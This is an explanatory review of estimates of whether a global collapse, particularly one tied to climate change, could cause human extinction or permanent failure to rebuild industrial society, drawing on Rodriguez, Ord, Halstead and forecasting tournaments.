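Rodriguez (2020) considers whether a collapse could wipe out humanity within a few decades, using three catastrophes of increasing severity. If half of all people died but the climate, roads and power lines were unharmed, she thinks extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely. She thinks it would be very unlikely if 90% died in a disaster that also wrecked infrastructure and severely cooled the climate. Even if 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people, she considers it fairly unlikely. Her best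 guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are her own judgements, based on reading and interviews.

Rodriguez argues in part that survivors would have time to learn to feed themselves. Food and other goods left in shops and warehouses could keep some of them alive for one to ten years. Many of the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers already know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez takes seriously the evidence that such skills are hard to learn. The Franklin Expedition, a party of more than 100 well-equipped Europeans, died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia. This is a strong reason to doubt that stranded city dwellers would manage, but it applies less to farmers who stay on land they know.

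The other part is that survivors would be scattered. If n groups each have a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

E = qⁿ

Rodriguez applies this to 8 million survivors and assumes that each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
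| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The last two rows look alarming only because the calculation uses the same 99% chance of dying out for a group of a million people as for a group of 1,000, which Rodriguez finds implausible. By her figures, 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth, if they found one another and the sexes were reasonably balanced.

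As she acknowledges, the weak point is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If a single danger had a 1% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 1% however many groups there were. A changed climate is a shared danger, since it affects all the groups at once, though not equally. Survivors might also avoid strangers for fear of disease, leaving some groups too small to last.

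### Rebuilding an industrial society

Rodriguez addressed the longer-term question in a draft on technological stagnation. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. It starts from a pessimistic case in which people lose industry and farming and go back to hunting and gathering.

She expects farming to return quickly in a suitable climate, because people invented it independently in several regions after the last ice age. Whether industry would return is harder to judge, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think China came close to one under the Song dynasty, which had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery by about 1100. Others think Britain's breakthrough depended on a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

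A single case is not enough to estimate how often farming societies industrialise, so Rodriguez tried two assumptions. If Britain's timing was fairly typical, they would take about 10,000 years on average, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. If Britain was very lucky, the average would be about 90,000 years.

She then estimated how much faster people would go the second time, by multiplying together several guesses.

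| Influence on the speed of recovery | Rodriguez's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, set against scarcer natural resources | 0.5–1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 |
| All combined | About 3–90 |

This shortens the expected recovery to between 100 and 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain was lucky. Most of the reduction comes from the multiplier for institutions and values, which she calls "very speculative". Without it, the other multipliers combine to about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could take twice as long as the first time.

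There is reason to expect knowledge to survive a collapse. Of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books in a dry climate can last for centuries. Survivors could also melt down scrap metal and take old machines apart to see how they worked. But having an example to copy is not always enough. After the Romans, builders largely lost the ability to make concrete for well over a thousand years, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations also tend to lose skills, because they have few teachers and few pupils who surpass their teachers.

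Archaeology and history give another rough guide to the pace of recovery. Melinda Zeder's 2011 review found that people in the Near East took around 2,000 years to go from their first attempts at farming to established agriculture. In 2024 Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer compared 23 regional histories and found that societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from simple to complex. Allowing another 500 years for industrialisation gives a total of about 5,000 years. This is a typical time for places that made each transition, so it does not show how often people would fail to make one.

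Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery by comparing her recovery times with a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the survival of the genus *Homo*. Using the looser limit for *Homo sapiens* alone, 1 in 87,000 a year, would reduce the chance of lasting 33,000 years to about 68%.

More importantly, the method assumes that people will eventually rebuild unless a natural disaster kills them first. It therefore cannot provide evidence against permanent stagnation, which is one of the outcomes in dispute.

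### What could prevent recovery

Depleted fuel is the best-known obstacle to recovery. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and much of the most accessible coal is now gone. Rodriguez replies that plenty remains. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Charcoal can also replace coal in many uses, including smelting.

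That answers the claim that no accessible coal is left, but the coal would help only survivors who lived near it or could transport it. The modern mine also relies on enormous machines. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure they would last through many collapses. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill concludes that leaving easily mined coal in the ground would keep it available for people who might need to rebuild.

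The climate could be a more lasting obstacle. When Rodriguez published her draft, she wrote that she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, probably mainly because of extreme, long-lasting warming. Farming might become much harder than it was for the first farmers. Survivors could not wait out warming from carbon dioxide as they could a nuclear winter, which would last about a decade.

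How much climate change would hinder recovery from a collapse depends on the amount of warming. Survivors of a collapse that killed most people would need only a small fraction of today's farmland, and at 2.7 °C of warming, large areas would still be cool enough for wheat. Those in the hottest regions might have to move to places whose soils and seasons they did not know. The danger would be much greater if low clouds broke up and added about 8 °C to the warming that had already happened. Halstead argues in *Climate Change & Longtermism* that such heat would hinder recovery from other disasters and prolong the period in which people have the means to destroy themselves but lack the institutions to prevent it.

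The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would outlast the states that built them. Many would become weaker or unusable within decades because they contain tritium, a form of hydrogen, half of which decays about every 12 years. But their plutonium and uranium last far longer, so a society that regained the necessary skills could reuse these materials before it had rebuilt anything like modern diplomacy.

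A second shock could also strike while people were still few, a possibility Rodriguez explicitly excludes from her analysis of extinction. The longer recovery takes, the more such shocks people would have to survive. If eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years, a 33,000-year recovery would probably include about two. The evidence from Toba suggests that scattered foragers could survive them, but a young farming society might lose several harvests and much of its progress.

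### Why biological recovery is a poor guide

Life's recovery after mass extinctions is weak evidence about how human societies would recover from collapse, because it depends on new species evolving, whereas people can relearn a lost skill from a book or a neighbour. Recovery on land typically took hundreds of thousands of years or more, while farming began little more than 10,000 years ago.

These timescales mean that if a collapse came with the loss of important pollinators or fish, no replacement would evolve in time to help the survivors, who would have to rebuild with whatever species were left. The timescales are not a reason to be pessimistic about how fast people can rebuild.

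### Published estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave the best-known estimate, about a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He gave nuclear war the same figure. His estimates are best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord said the climate risk had fallen, but gave no new number. Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of the four main scenarios climate scientists had used. Scientists had also narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide. The earlier likely range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. The new likely range is 2.5 to 4 °C, with a 1 in 20 chance of more than 5 °C. Ord had seen much of the danger in the high end, so he thought the narrower range reduced the risk.

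In the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, one commenter pointed out that Ord had covered emissions and warming but not the damage at each level of warming. Between its 2014 and 2022 reports, the IPCC had lowered the temperatures at which it expects serious harm, in some categories by about a degree. A reply accepted this as "a serious negative update" and suggested "mixed" as a better summary than "down". The commenter still expected the lower projected warming to matter more than the lower harm thresholds. The ETH Zurich finding that the best-performing models project about 25% more warming is another reason for caution about Ord's revision.

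Halstead built several models of extinction from the direct effects of warming and struggled to get the chance above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He modelled indirect risk in stages, from climate change to war between major powers and then to an existential catastrophe. His best guess for this risk was also about 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic estimate was 1 in 1,000.

Halstead assumed that all of this indirect risk comes from conflict between India and either Pakistan or China, because he saw little connection between warming and US rivalries with China or Russia. His pessimistic version assumes that climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and that civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between the two countries, which makes climate change responsible for about 7% of the risk of war. The final estimate also depends on a judgement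 about how likely such a war is to lead to disaster through engineered diseases, artificial intelligence or weapons not yet invented.

The summary of *Climate Change & Longtermism* presents 1 in 100,000 as the indirect existential risk from climate change as a whole, but this estimate comes from a model of great-power war. The model leaves out collapse that begins with disruptions to food and trade, as well as the effect of a hotter climate on recovery from other disasters. Halstead considers these dangers elsewhere and thinks they are small, which is reasonable.

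Forecasting tournaments offer only indirect evidence. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 1%. The organisers counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, so these figures exclude a permanent collapse that leaves more survivors. The organisers also did not ask for a separate estimate of extinction from climate change.

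| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from climate change within 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | Rounded personal judgement |
| Halstead | Extinction from the direct effects of warming, over all time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | Several models |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe through great-power war | 1 in 100,000; pessimistically 1 in 1,000 | A chain of estimated probabilities |
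| Tournament, 2023 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% (superforecasters), 6% (experts) | Median forecasts |

*Extinction of the human species*, the 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives no estimate of its own for the risk from climate change. He thinks it would be very hard for even several disasters combined to cause extinction. He also doubts that anyone can assign robust probabilities to events that are unprecedented or involve many interacting causes, and he thinks Ord's estimates involve some guesswork. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimate for climate change is too high.

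A commenter in the forum thread *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* agrees with Thorstad and criticises a 2023 projection by Richards and colleagues that about 6 billion people would starve by 2100 if the world warmed by 8–12 °C or more. The commenter objects that the projection holds the area of cropland constant, when farmers would probably move to new land. Even under this projection, which assumes warming far beyond what current policies imply, billions of people would survive. Calling this global catastrophe existential would therefore require a further argument about recovery.

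*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that such estimates may stay uncertain by orders of magnitude even after a great deal of research. A dispute in the discussion of Ord's talk shows why. A commenter named Vasco put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, some 843,000 times lower than the figure he attributed to Ord. Others replied that he was not allowing enough for the chance that his model was wrong. A 1% chance that the true risk was 1 in a million would alone contribute 1 in 100 million, well over a thousand times his estimate. Vasco answered that the weight a model deserves depends partly on how plausible its predictions are. Very low risk estimates for climate change have the same problem, since they can be no more reliable than the assumption that the model has left out nothing important.

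### A product of three factors

A simple formula shows where the estimates for climate change can diverge:

R = W × C × N

W is the chance of severe warming, C is the chance that such warming causes a global collapse, and N is the chance that humanity never recovers from that collapse. The inputs below are invented for illustration. Neither Ord nor Halstead calculated his estimate this way.

| Inputs | Severe warming (W) | Collapse, given that warming (C) | No recovery, given that collapse (N) | Result (R) |
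|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 5% | 1% | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pessimistic | 5% | 20% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

Both rows use a 5% chance of severe warming, which is also Halstead's estimate of the chance of 4 °C under 2022 policies. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from C and N, so two people could agree about emissions, climate sensitivity and every past warm period and still disagree by a factor of 100 about existential risk.

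The fossil record does very little to settle such a disagreement. It is good evidence that parts of the Earth would remain habitable, which makes human extinction less likely. But fossils cannot show whether governments would keep trading food during a run of bad harvests, or whether survivors' descendants would build another industrial economy. Archaeology and history are somewhat more useful, although they contain no example of a worldwide industrial collapse.

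The formula also leaves out the possibility that milder warming causes a collapse. Suppose the other 95% of cases each had a 0.1% chance of collapse, a tenth of the optimistic figure, and the same 2% chance of no recovery after a collapse. They would add about 1 in 50,000 to the total risk, twice as much as the severe cases. An estimate based only on extreme warming can therefore miss most of the risk, even if moderate warming is much less dangerous.

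Collapses with causes other than climate change are also missing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pandemic or a war has a 10% chance of causing a global collapse this century, and that a hotter climate raises the chance of that collapse being permanent from 2% to 3%. Climate change would then add 1 in 1,000 to existential risk without causing any collapse itself. If it raised the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would add 1 in 100,000. Rodriguez and Halstead give reasons to think that extreme warming would make recovery harder, but neither estimates how much difference 2.7 °C would make.
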